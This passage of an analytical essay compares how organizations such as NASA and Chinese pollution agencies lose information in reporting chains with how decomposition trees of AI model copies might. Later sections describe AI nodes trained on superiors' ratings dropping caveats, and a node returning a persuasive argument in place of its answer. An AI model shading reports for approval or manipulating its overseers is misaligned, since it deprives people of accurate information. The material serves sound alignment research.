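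Wade Robison, Boisjoly and two colleagues replied to Tufte in 2002. They said that his graph mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, that the engineers didn't have the temperatures he used, and that he had plotted the wrong kind of damage. The engineers feared gas blowing past a ring that was slow to seal, while his index also counted erosion. Boisjoly was defending his own work, but the reply is fair about what a few engineers could assemble in an afternoon. It is less convincing about the year before, because Thiokol and Marshall had known since January 1985 that cold might matter and nobody had compared temperature with damage.

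Marshall also had stronger evidence than any count of flights. In August 1985 Thiokol had reported a bench test in which a compressed ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F the ring had still not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes. But Thiokol had added that it had no reason to think the primary seal would ever fail, and Mulloy had two tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, though not in an actual joint. Managers who had these results and still believed the secondary ring would seal might also have found reasons to discount a scatterplot.

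### Columbia, seventeen years later

In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had treated falling foam much as it had treated eroding O-rings. The original design allowed neither, but NASA came to treat both as routine after flights survived them. It was working on a fix for each, without urgency, when the accidents happened.

The engineers' slides on the foam strike were also flawed before Don McCormack gave his three-minute summary. The title of one slide described the test data as indicating "conservatism", suggesting that the real damage would be less than predicted. The last line gave the volume of the foam, which the engineers then estimated at 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 in the tests. This 640-fold difference undercut the title, but a hurried reader could miss it even though no one had left it out. The board's finding that supporting information drops out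 in successive briefings also fits the reviews of February 1985, in which the word "acceptable" remained after every reason for doubting it had dropped out.

The requests for images of Columbia's wing failed for another reason. When Linda Ham, who chaired the management team, learned that someone had approached the military, she asked other managers whether they required pictures. None did, so she ended the effort. She was trying to find the source of the request, as a careful manager should, but she asked only people at her own level and not the engineers who wanted the pictures.

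Thiokol's engineers reached a clear recommendation. Marshall's managers heard it, but Thiokol's executives reversed it the same night, and it never reached Level II. Columbia's engineers never recommended action on the basis of their analysis, and their doubts about it disappeared on the way up. The booster engineers had also left a series of memos showing their growing concern, but the board found no similar series about foam. A rule requiring Level III to pass on every contractor's objection, even a withdrawn one, might have saved Challenger, but for Columbia there would have been no objection about the wing to pass on.

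### Confidence, rivalry and pressure

The records leave little doubt that people dropped the temperature evidence as they condensed the February 1985 reviews, that a change in what counted as an anomaly removed erosion from later reports, and that Kilminster sent Marshall a conclusion without reporting the dissent. The reasons for these omissions are much harder to establish.

Mulloy said he did not tell Aldrich about the conference call because it concerned a Level III matter that his level had resolved, and because the launch broke no rule. But Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at the launch site, thought that rivalry between NASA's centers had played a part, since Aldrich worked for Johnson. He said that Marshall had always reported such things before. Mulloy and Reinartz did tell Lucas, their own director, which suggests that they had some reason besides thinking the issue trivial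 for not telling Aldrich. But Lucas had heard about the call in advance and asked them to keep him informed, while Aldrich had done neither.

Thiokol's reversal is just as ambiguous. The Rogers Commission concluded that the company reversed itself to accommodate a major customer. Thiokol could earn up to 14 percent of the contract's value for saving money and delivering on time but at most 1 percent for its safety record, though a failed mission would have brought a large penalty. It was also negotiating that month with NASA, which was inviting competitors to bid for some of the work. Prendergast's employee, who moves his report toward what he thinks his boss believes, would have behaved much as Lund did after hearing that Hardy was appalled. An honest engineer who respected Hardy and wondered what he himself had missed would have done the same, and Lund described his reaction that way. Mason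 said Hardy's remark made little difference to his own thinking.

The sentence that Marshall had Thiokol delete in August 1985 raises the same difficulty. Mulloy did not believe cold was the cause, so he could have thought the sentence misleading. Leaving it out also spared Marshall from explaining to Headquarters why it had no temperature limit for the joint.

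## How organizations get around their own reporting lines

Few large organizations depend on their reporting lines alone. In *Inside Bureaucracy*, Downs described four ways leaders guard against distorted reports. They get reports from several people with overlapping duties, correct for each person's known bias, bypass the layers between themselves and a source, and use messages that nobody can reword on the way up. Wilensky's remedies included contacts outside the regular channels, task forces, inspection and well-informed outsiders.

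Some ways of bypassing the reporting line let a leader see the original evidence, while others give him another summary. A director who walks through a plant can see a broken machine for himself. If he sends an inspector instead, he gets a second report. It may be more honest than the plant manager's, but the inspector also had to decide what to leave out.

### Overlapping reporters

A leader who hears about a plant from its manager, its accountant and its safety officer can compare what they report, which helps counter both omissions and slanting. Downs wrote in 1964 that duplicate channels look inefficient, but that top officials need them to check how much the official channels distort information.

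Suppose three people report separately to a director about a plant, and each has a one-in-two chance of mentioning a certain fault in a machine. If they decide independently what to mention, the chance that the director hears nothing about the fault is one in eight, compared with one in two if he had only one report. But he has to read three times as much, and he gains nothing if all three work from the same summary. He also gains little if their bonuses all depend on the plant's record, because they will tend to leave out the same things. When their reports conflict, he knows that something is wrong but not whom to believe, and he may have to inspect the machine himself.

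Leaders can get some overlapping reports without paying for extra reporters. Wilensky pointed out that the organizations that receive a product know how good it is. A Soviet metalworking plant that got defective steel complained as much as an American plant would, whatever the steel mill had reported to its ministry.

### Correcting for a reporter's bias

Most superiors were once subordinates and, as Downs noted in his book, remember how they slanted their own reports. They can therefore try to correct for the slant in the reports they now receive, without setting up a new channel.

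Suppose a project will take ten weeks. The engineer in charge wants approval for it and always reports 20 percent less time than he expects, so he reports eight weeks. His superior knows his habit, divides eight by 0.8 and gets ten.

The correction stops working once the engineer expects it. If he wants her to believe the figure is eight weeks, he reports 6.4, and she divides by 0.8 and gets eight. If she notices and divides by 0.64 instead, he can report an even lower number. The plant manager in the cheap-talk example couldn't convey an exact figure for the same reason.

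She may also misjudge the bias. If an honest engineer reports ten weeks and she corrects his estimate too, she will plan for 12.5. He may then lose the project to someone who shades their estimate, which gives him a reason to shade his next time.

Misjudgments compound when a report passes through several layers. Suppose four people in turn each cut 10 percent from their time estimate before reporting it. If each receiver assumes the cut was 20 percent and corrects for that, the estimate grows by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, with each report.

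| How receivers treat the reports | What the top believes about a ten-week project |
|---|---|
| Nobody corrects | 6.6 weeks |
| Everyone corrects for 10 percent | 10 weeks |
| Everyone corrects for 20 percent | 16 weeks |

Here the wrong correction leaves senior managers further from the truth than no correction would. Even if they judge a report's bias perfectly, they can correct only what is in the report. A director may know that a plant manager hides faults without knowing which machine is broken.

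### Messages that nobody can reword

If a report consists of a number or a fixed code, the people who pass it up the hierarchy can only forward it or hold it back. This protects it from both honest rewording, such as Ham's restatement of McCormack's finding, and deliberate softening. The Argentine bank's audited figures were reports of this kind.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the form's questions beforehand, which helps only if that person knows what will matter. A loan officer can send a score of 5 for professionalism through any number of layers unchanged, but the score doesn't convey what he meant by it. A fixed form also doesn't stop anyone from entering a false figure at the start, as happened with the waiting times in Phoenix.

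### Automatic air monitors in China

Organizations can go further by sending readings straight to the top, bypassing the local official. The best causal evidence on any of these remedies comes from such a change in China. The central government judged local officials partly on air quality, but the officials' own environmental bureaus collected and submitted the readings without outside validation. A bureau could omit very polluted hours or record a lower number. The government then required monitoring stations to send it their readings in real time.

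In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied 654 stations in 123 cities that had to switch by 1 January 2013 or 1 January 2014. They focused on PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometers across, which the stations measured with the same equipment before and after the switch. They used a regression discontinuity design to estimate whether reported pollution jumped on the day a city switched, after allowing for its trend before and after. There was no reason for actual pollution to jump that day, so a jump in reported pollution would suggest that the reporting had changed.

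| Stations compared | Jump in reported PM10 (micrograms per cubic meter) |
|---|---|
| All | 35 |
| Cities with the 2013 deadline | 28 |
| Cities with the 2014 deadline | 65 |
| Cities that switched exactly on their deadline | 57 |

The overall jump in reported pollution equals 35 percent of the average level reported after automation. Satellite readings showed no jump. A city could have hidden past underreporting by switching to automated monitoring when pollution was about to fall for the season, but the cities that waited for their deadline had a larger jump than average. Reported levels also stayed 24 to 32 percent higher over the following year, in a comparison with nearby stations that had not yet switched.

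Officials seem to have underreported PM10 to improve their cities' scores on the index the central government used to judge them. PM10 determined that index more than 90 percent of the time, so officials had much less to gain from lowering the figures for nitrogen dioxide and sulfur dioxide. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent, and reported sulfur dioxide did not clearly change. Carelessness would probably have affected all three pollutants.

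Only some cities underreported. Of the 74 that Greenstone and colleagues could examine individually, 33 had a statistically clear increase, and underreporting was more common in poorer and more polluted cities. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the main result and found that it held when they changed how they controlled for weather.

Automation also added an alert for when neighboring stations disagreed, and it raised the readings required for a daily average from 12 hours to 20. Greenstone and colleagues found that the stricter data requirements alone could not explain the jump. But the jump still measures the effect of the whole system, including the threat of getting caught, and not only the effect of taking officials out of the reporting channel.

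### Distortion in the new channel

City governments still ran the automated stations, and some officials began to interfere with the air around the sensors by spraying water near them. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. The readings reached Beijing unaltered, but they were already false when the sensors recorded them.

In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms. It paid the firms directly and assigned each one cities in several provinces, so that none would grow close to local officials. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities got around this by giving the firms other work. In 2015, a city and a firm that did business at some point had a 12.5 percent chance of a contract in a given quarter. After the handover, that chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for firms that ran the city's stations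 than for firms that did not. The increase appeared only in cities whose leaders were still young enough to be promoted.

After a city signed such a contract, reported pollution fell but satellite readings did not. Local regulators also took less action against polluting firms within 15 kilometers of a station. By a rough calculation, the contracts undid 65 to 130 percent of the improvement from outsourcing in the cities that signed them.

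This evidence is weaker than the evidence on automation, because cities chose whether and when to sign. Fisman and colleagues argue that this probably leads them to underestimate the effect, since a firm hoping for a contract might lower the readings before it got one. Even if their estimate of the damage is too high, officials had an incentive to get around each reform, because the central government continued to judge them by the readings.

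### Inspectors, outsiders and task forces

Inspection is meant to break the subordinate's monopoly on local knowledge, but inspectors often need his help to do their work. Wilensky gives the example of examiners from the US Bureau of the Budget, who depended on the agencies they examined for information. When an agency was open with its examiner and gave him figures he could trust, he often became an advocate for its programs, even though the bureau had sent him to question the agency's case. This required no bribery, and he may have been right about the programs.

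Who pays an inspector also affects what the inspector reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative in an experiment published in 2013. For a random group of plants, auditors were assigned by chance, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The regulator still received a summary, but from an auditor with less reason to distort it, and the repeat measurements gave the regulator some access to the original record.

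Outside contacts reduce subordinates' control over what their superior hears. A lobbyist, a lawyer or a former employee can tell a leader about criticism of his organization that his own managers may prefer to keep from him. But these outsiders also give him summaries, and they have their own interests. The leader chooses whom to call, so he can easily end up with people who agree with him.

A task force is a group of specialists from different departments who work together on one problem and then return to their regular jobs. It works against the parochialism that Wilensky blamed on specialization, because members can see how their facts bear on one another's. Wilensky thought task forces might suit crises and high policy best, but he had little evidence beyond their adoption by fast-growing technology companies such as IBM.

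Columbia's Debris Assessment Team was also a temporary group of specialists, but its findings went up through McCormack and Ham like any other report. A task force shortens the chain above it only if it reports directly to the person who decides.

### Confidential reports from pilots

The Aviation Safety Reporting System gives people who work in American aviation a permanent way around their organizations' reporting lines. It grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines' pilots.

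The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports, and the new system began in 1976.

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker writes an account of what happened and sends it to NASA.
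2. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may phone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA removes the names and sends the reporter back the part of the form that identifies him, as proof that he filed it.
4. If the report describes a hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can deal with it. Many reports also go into a public database.

The FAA promises not to fine a pilot or suspend his license for a violation if he reports it within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, with no crime or accident involved, and he must have had no other violation in the previous five years.

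This removes much of the fear that keeps people silent, and it also gets around the division between airlines. Readers of the database get close to the original record because they can see the reporter's own account, not only an agency's conclusion about it. Reports from pilots and others rose from about 400 a month in the early years to more than 8,000 a month by the late 2010s.

The effect on accidents is much harder to establish. The system covered the whole country from the start, so there is no comparable group of pilots without it, and flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons. The number of reports on a hazard also doesn't show how common it is, because pilots choose what to report and have the strongest reason to file when they fear a penalty.

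Reports also can't prevent accidents unless someone acts on them. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Pilots had earlier used the reporting system to describe close encounters with helicopters there. The National Transportation Safety Board later counted 15,214 occasions in a little over three years when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically.

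### Technical authority at NASA

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority. The managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and budget also controlled its technical requirements and could waive them. The board wanted to give these powers to engineers who had no responsibility for cost or schedule and whose funding came directly from headquarters. Only these engineers would be able to grant waivers. They would also decide what counted as an anomaly, a power that had let Marshall drop O-ring erosion from its reports.

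NASA put its chief engineer in charge of the new authority, and in 2006 changed the arrangement to rely more on its field centers. Under the revised system, engineers and safety staff can take a disagreement up a chain separate from the program's managers, as far as NASA's administrator.

The clearest example of its use came in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" because foam might still come off parts of the fuel tank. They did not appeal, since the crew could take shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch, and the shuttle returned safely. Unlike Moore and Aldrich before Challenger, Griffin knew that senior engineers objected and why, though this does not show that he decided well.

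The flight record can't show whether the reform made the shuttle safer. NASA flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing another crew. But it had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and if that rate had continued unchanged, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been

```
(111/113)^22 ≈ 0.68
```

or about two in three. NASA also redesigned the tank and began inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so even a much longer safe record would not have isolated the effect of the technical authority.

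Technical authority gives an organization two chains of command. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* (*Management Science*, 1984) used Williamson's model to simulate such dual hierarchies in organizations with 3 to 11 levels. It compared them with mentoring and with closer ties between superiors and their immediate subordinates. It concluded that dual hierarchies suit small organizations and those with high turnover, while mentoring suits large ones with low turnover.

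Suppose a message goes up two chains that fail independently, and has a 90 percent chance of getting through each link. With three levels, the chance that it arrives by at least one chain is 96 percent, compared with 81 percent for a single chain. With eleven levels, the second chain raises the chance from 35 percent to 58 percent, which is a bigger improvement, but the message still gets lost about four times in ten.

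The 1984 results come from a model rather than observed organizations. They concern how much control leaders keep, not how accurate their subordinates' reports are. Two real chains may also fail together, for example if engineers in both rely on the same flawed analysis.

### Overload and authority

Every bypass takes up some of the attention that the layers were supposed to save. The director in the earlier example has 1,000 field staff and can read 100 pages a week. If ten of them each sent him their ten pages directly, he would have no time left for his managers' reports. Hiring someone to read those pages for him would add another layer. One of Downs's laws is that any attempt to control one complex organization tends to generate another.

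Bypasses can also weaken the managers they skip. A manager can hardly hold his staff to a decision they can always appeal to his boss, and he may learn of a problem only when his boss asks why he did nothing about it. Economists have argued that a strict chain of command helps with hiring, because a manager whose subordinates can impress his boss directly has a reason not to hire anyone good enough to replace him.

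Leaders do not always want to know more. Downs thought top officials fear thorough investigation by outsiders because they realize that much of what their organization does makes no sense given its formal goals. A leader with this fear may prefer a task force whose members he can choose.

Spot checks are an easier way to get back to the original record. (Some systems of language models allow for them by attaching a pointer to the full output.) Suppose a manager shades one report in ten, and his superior checks five randomly chosen reports a week against the underlying records. If a check always reveals the shading, she has a 41 percent chance of finding a shaded report in the first week and an 88 percent chance within four weeks. The manager may stop shading if he knows this. But if only one report in a thousand omits an important fact, checking five gives her only a 0.5 percent chance of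 finding the omission.

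## What organizational findings predict for a decomposition tree

Unlike plant managers, the nodes of a decomposition tree have no bonuses to protect by distorting their reports. The tree's designer can also spot-check any node or give it direct access to the original record. Whether the designer needs these measures depends on how much information the tree loses when every node reports honestly.

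### One caveat in a tree of 64 leaves

Suppose a city is deciding whether to build a tunnel, and the relevant records run to 128,000 words. The 64 nodes at the bottom of the tree, its leaves, each read 2,000 words and return a 100-word answer. Each node above them reads four answers and also returns 100 words.

| Layer | Nodes | Words each node reads | Words the layer sends up |
|---|---|---|---|
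| Leaves | 64 | 2,000 | 6,400 |
| Second | 16 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Third | 4 | 400 | 400 |
| Top | 1 | 400 | the final answer |

The top node decides from 400 words that summarize 128,000. An equal share of those 400 words would be about six per leaf.

One leaf reads a ground survey of a tunnel route and has to say whether the ground is firm enough to tunnel through. According to the survey, it is. But the drillers took all their samples in a dry summer, and the groundwater could be much higher in a wet year. The following has to happen for this caveat to affect the decision.

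1. The leaf notices the dates of the samples, sees why they matter, and spends some of its 100 words on them.
2. The second-layer node keeps the caveat when it combines this answer with three others that report no problem. It hasn't seen the survey, so it can't judge how serious the point is.
3. The third-layer node keeps the caveat too, and keeps it specific. "Some uncertainty remains about the ground" would take up almost as much space and give the top node nothing to act on.
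4. The top node recognizes that a wet year could change the decision.

If each of the three writers below the top keeps a caveat 90 percent of the time, it reaches the top 73 percent of the time. Raising that to 95 percent would require each writer to keep it more than 98 percent of the time.

The nodes can't solve this by keeping every caveat. If every leaf had an eight-word caveat, such as "The samples all come from one dry summer," a second-layer node would need 32 words for the caveats from its four leaves. A third-layer node covers 16 leaves and would need 128 words, but it may write only 100. So nodes that have not read the records have to choose which caveats to drop.

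### Losses that need no motive

Condensation carries over to the tree most directly, because it follows from message length. Uncertainty absorption also carries over, and it does more harm with 64 leaves than with eight inspectors. If each inspector's part has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious fault, the chance of at least one in the machine is 8 percent. If each leaf's record has the same chance of a serious problem, the chance of at least one in the tree's records is 47 percent.

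A leaf has one advantage over most employees, because it answers a particular question. A weekly report has to serve purposes its writer can't foresee, but 100 words may be enough to answer a well-chosen question. A narrow question can also lead the leaf to leave out something important, however. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes research at Ought, a nonprofit that studied whether people can solve hard problems by dividing them into "self-contained" subtasks. A worker should be able to do his part of a physics problem without having seen the problem or even knowing that it concerns physics. Such a worker would be an extreme case of Wilensky's parochial specialist. Similarly, a leaf that is asked whether the ground is firm, and knows nothing else about the task, has little reason to mention groundwater.

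The drift of reports toward prior expectations also applies to a decomposition tree. Griffiths and Kalish assume a shared prior, which is doubtful for the managers of a bank but close to true for copies of one model. The tree is therefore unlikely to contain a node with unusual expectations that would resist the drift.

However, the tree is shallow, so a leaf's finding passes through only three readers. With the mistakes and expectations assumed in the earlier inspection example, 30 percent of third readers would still believe in a fault the inspector had found. If writers made a mistake only once in a thousand notes, 97 percent would still believe in it. The drift should therefore be small when nodes write accurately, and largest for vague findings that contradict what the model learned to expect in training.

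Divided evidence may be the most serious problem. Suppose another leaf reads the specifications for the tunnel's pumps and finds that the engineers sized them for the water levels in the ground survey. That sounds like good practice on its own, but combined with the dry summer, it means the pumps may be too small in a wet year. A node can notice this only if both facts reach it, and how many levels they must pass through depends on how the question was split.

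| Where the two leaves are | Share of all pairs of leaves | Chance that both facts reach a common node |
|---|---|---|
| Under the same second-layer node | 5% | 81% |
| Under the same third-layer node, but different second-layer nodes | 19% | 66% |
| Under different third-layer nodes | 76% | 53% |

The last column again assumes that each writer keeps each fact nine times in ten, which is optimistic here because neither fact looks like a warning on its own. A sensible split would put related records together more often than chance, but only where whoever split the question foresaw that they were related.

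Soft information should pass somewhat better between copies of one model than between people, because the copies probably interpret a grade such as the Argentine bank's 5 for professionalism in much the same way. The reasons for the grade would still remain in the leaf.

### Interests and approval

Copies that share one goal should have no career reason to shade their reports. In Crawford and Sobel's model, this corresponds to a bias b of zero, which lets the sender report exact figures.

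Training can bring shading back if developers reward a node for answers that the node above rates highly. The node above hasn't seen the record, so it can judge an answer only by how clear and useful it seems and how well it fits the other answers. Suppose it rates "the ground is firm" nine out of ten, but rates the same answer with the caveat about the dry summer eight, because the caveat makes its own answer harder to write. Each round of training makes the higher-rated answer more likely, and eventually the leaf drops the caveat. Prendergast's engineer had the same incentive when his bonus depended on agreeing with his boss.

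Developers could instead reward the whole tree when its final answer is right. Nodes would no longer be rewarded for satisfying the node above, but all 85 would share a single score. If sampling dates change the right answer to one question in fifty, the leaf's mention of them will seldom raise the score, and when it does, the score doesn't show which node was responsible.

A tree trained only to imitate people has no such reward, but if it imitates them well, it may still hold back bad news. People do this even with strangers, as the lost postcards showed.

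### Wentworth's objection from real companies

In his 2016 description of HCH, a decomposition tree, Christiano wrote that he didn't know whether versions people could build would match the abilities of the algorithms inside them. He expected a more cautious human to make the system less capable, but more likely to reflect that human's judgment.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth was much more pessimistic. In 2022 he called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and predicted that it would fail for the reasons real bureaucracies do. He said this was a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions and that his considered opinions were usually kinder.

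Wentworth argued that most people in bureaucracies are decent and trying to help, so giving every node good intentions would leave the main problem unsolved. Organizations lack people who can divide work so that the parts fit together. For example, a business owner knows what he wants from a contract, and his lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expected an owner who was also a legal expert to write a better contract than the two of them together. He had seen the same thing with product designers and programmers. He saw no general solution, even though companies would profit greatly from one.

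He granted that markets and production lines divide some work very well. But a method for aligning AI would have to divide almost every question it was applied to, and one subproblem that people can't divide could spoil the result.

A researcher who agreed with him described designing hardware in teams of about ten. The members had to explain things to one another constantly, because the best answer to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm. The researcher thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed completely. His teams faced the same problem as in the example of the pumps and the dry summer, and they handled it by talking across specialties, which nodes in separate branches can't do.

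Critics replied that Wentworth had relied on two features of human organizations that copies lack. First, they said, people have different interests, and most economic theories of why firms are inefficient depend on that. Second, people are expensive, while a tree could add coordinators cheaply. On interests, Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people where hardly anyone was angling for credit, and coordination problems were still common. This evidence is relevant, but it is one person's recollection, and he didn't say how much of the trouble came from lost information. On cost, he argued that if hiring more coordinators kept helping, one would expect institutions to spend the largest part of their budgets on them, and most spend far less than that.

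Another participant in the debate described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The residents trusted one another to report their exposure honestly but still spent hours a week negotiating rules about food and visits. Most of the negotiating stopped after they switched to charging $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. Honest people evidently still have trouble learning how much an action burdens someone else. But the residents also wanted different things, so the case doesn't show that copies with one goal would have the same trouble.

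Wentworth was more willing to accept another reply, that a designer can work out a good procedure once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to teach it to each employee. He thought proposals that rely on this advantage should make it central and test it on people. In the 64-leaf tree, a single instruction could reserve 20 of every 100 words for caveats. That would help the mention of the dry summer get past the first two writers, but the third-layer node would still have room for only two of the 16 caveats below it.

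The critics also argued that a tree could be far larger than any bureaucracy. If each node asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a tree of about 2^100 workers. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies' problems seem to get worse with size. A larger tree can lose more information if the extra workers add layers, since each fact is condensed more times, but it should lose less if they reread the records and check the answers.

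Wentworth also described a danger that honest reporting doesn't prevent. A node far down the tree might ignore its question and return an argument that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something. If the argument is compelling, node after node will pass it on, whether or not it is true. In the 64-leaf tree, three writers in a row have chosen whatever reaches the top, and in a larger tree it has been chosen over more alternatives. This predicts false alarms. The same tree could easily also lose real warnings through condensation, since a writer is likely to choose an urgent appeal over a dull remark about sampling dates.

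### Ought's experiments with people

From September to November 2018, Ought ran an experiment, described by Goldhaber and Evans, to test dividing work among people. Each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then passed his notes and code to someone new to the problem. The players solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and needing the full ten minutes to read it. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left him a separate task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Wentworth heard a harsher account, in which someone would eventually ignore the document and solve the whole problem in five minutes.

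The experiment supports Wentworth only in part. The players worked in a line and nobody had to shorten the notes, so their trouble resembled the director's overload more than the loss of a caveat. Goldhaber drew few conclusions from it because he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

In a later experiment, Ought (2020) had participants judge arguments for claims about movie reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. People who judged only the main claim did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Judging the steps separately was more accurate, because false claims tended to rest on at least one step that looked implausible. But participants disagreed a great deal, and the result depended on how the researchers combined the judgments. Local checks can evidently find some errors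 in an argument, but the experiment doesn't show that they would find a missing caveat.

### Patel's firm of copies

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, expects AI organizations to avoid most of the losses that human ones suffer. He writes that Google's chief executive gets filtered reports and dashboards and can't know what hundreds of teams are doing. In an automated firm, copies of the chief executive could replace the 30,000 middle managers. Since the copies would share the same goals and judgment, none would pursue its own interests at the firm's expense.

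A central copy would also learn from everything the other copies had seen. They could pass it their internal representations, the numbers a model computes as it reads, instead of putting their findings into words. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and says he is 25 percent sure the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

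The argument about motives seems sound if training does give the copies one goal. But the copies share only what they knew before they read different records. The relay participant said that working with strangers felt like returning to his own project after a break, when poor notes forced him to work out again what he had done. He had lost information even though he was as close to a copy of his earlier self as a person can be.

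Internal representations could carry far more than 100 words, which would weaken the prediction about condensation. If the central copy could take in all 128,000 words, the city would not need a tree for this question. The problem would return with records too long for that copy, because the data processing inequality holds for numbers as well as words. Patel also lists explicit summaries among the ways copies might report, and these would lose information as other summaries do. In a footnote, he considers whether a narrow channel might be useful because it forces the sender to compress information into insight.

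The larger difficulty is that a decomposition tree is supposed to help a human judge the answer. Patel expects shareholders to know roughly nothing about a firm whose AI managers know everything. A person at the top of the tree is in much the same position. He can't read the copies' internal representations, so the final report to him still has to be a short text, however well the copies understand one another.

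### Asking again, quoting and rerunning

The nodes in the example tree read 136,400 words in all, including one another's answers. A follow-up question to the ground survey would mean rereading 2,000 words and passing along two or three short answers, which is less than 2 percent of that total. Because follow-up questions require so little reading, the first answer doesn't have to contain everything, and this weakens the prediction about condensation. But follow-up questions help only if something prompts them. An answer that says "some uncertainty remains about the ground" might prompt one, while "the ground is firm" probably won't.

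A node can also quote the record word for word, or attach a pointer that opens it. Ought's 2018 design let workers pass pointers because a whole book would not fit into a question. Quotation weakens the prediction about drift, which assumes that each reader sees only what the previous one wrote, but a node still chooses which sentences to quote. A pointer also gives access to what was left out. One attached to "the ground is firm" would lead to the dry summer even if no node had mentioned it. But the top node would need a reason to open that record rather than the other 63, and opening all of them would mean reading everything.

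Running the same leaf several times helps against accidental omissions. If a leaf omits the caveat one time in five by chance, three independent runs will all omit it less than 1 percent of the time. But copies are much less independent than three people. If the leaf omits the caveat because its question didn't mention water, every rerun will probably omit it too. When the evidence is divided among leaves, rerunning the tree with a different split of the question is more useful, because it can bring different records together.

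A decomposition tree may do worse than an organization of the same shape in one respect. People talk outside their reporting lines, which is how news of the weaknesses at Los Alamos spread around Washington despite 18 layers of executives. Nodes in separate branches can't exchange information unless the designer provides a channel. Without one, a fact left out of the written answers can't reach the nodes above.

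### Five predictions

A researcher could test the following predictions by planting facts in the records of a 64-leaf tree made of copies of one model. The organizational findings suggest the direction of each result but not its size, so the thresholds are guesses.

1. A caveat in one leaf's record that should change the final answer will reach the top less than half as often as the conclusion it qualifies, even though no node gains by leaving it out.
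2. When the right answer depends on two facts that seem harmless separately, the tree will get it right at least 20 percentage points more often if the two leaves report to the same node than if their answers meet only at the top. Telling every leaf the original question will narrow the gap.
3. When a record contradicts what the model expected, reports of it will change toward the expectation more often than away from it, and the difference will grow with each layer. Making every answer quote the sentence it relies on will remove at least half of the difference.
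4. Rerunning leaves will help less than chance suggests. If leaves omit planted caveats in 40 percent of runs, three independent runs would all miss a caveat 6 percent of the time. The actual figure will be above 15 percent.
5. Nodes trained on ratings from the node above will mention fewer caveats than they did before training, but nodes trained on whether the final answer was correct will not. If the ratings make no difference, the approval of a superior is not enough to bring shading back among copies.

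## Experiments on reports between language models

Most experiments relevant to these predictions use simpler arrangements than a tree of 64 leaves. In some, reports go up one step to a reader or a coordinating model. In others, reports pass along a chain from one model to its successor, and in a few, instructions go down to a helper. Most of the models act as agents, which work through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a search engine.

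### What one summary drops

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied a single step of reporting by having ten language models summarize abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals. They compared the 4,900 summaries with the originals, counting a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without saying how many, put a past finding in the present tense, or recommended an action.

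One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, taken once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes but did not affect their body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index.

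Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries had one for each of four models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested in March 2025.

| Model | Asked for a summary | Also told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that developers train models on ratings from people who prefer confident, widely applicable answers, which would be a case of shading reports to win approval, but they did not test this.

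The study also compared model summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that medical experts had written for other experts. The experts' summaries were about as cautious as the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than in the experts' summaries. Press officers might have written less cautious summaries than the experts did.

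These figures probably overstate how often a summary would mislead anyone, because a change of tense alone counted as a generalization. Few doctors would act differently on reading that surgery "is" rather than "was" associated with less cancer. The models tested are also old by now, and later ones may behave differently. But most of the newer models in the study generalized more than the older ones, so there is little reason to assume that the problem goes away as models improve.

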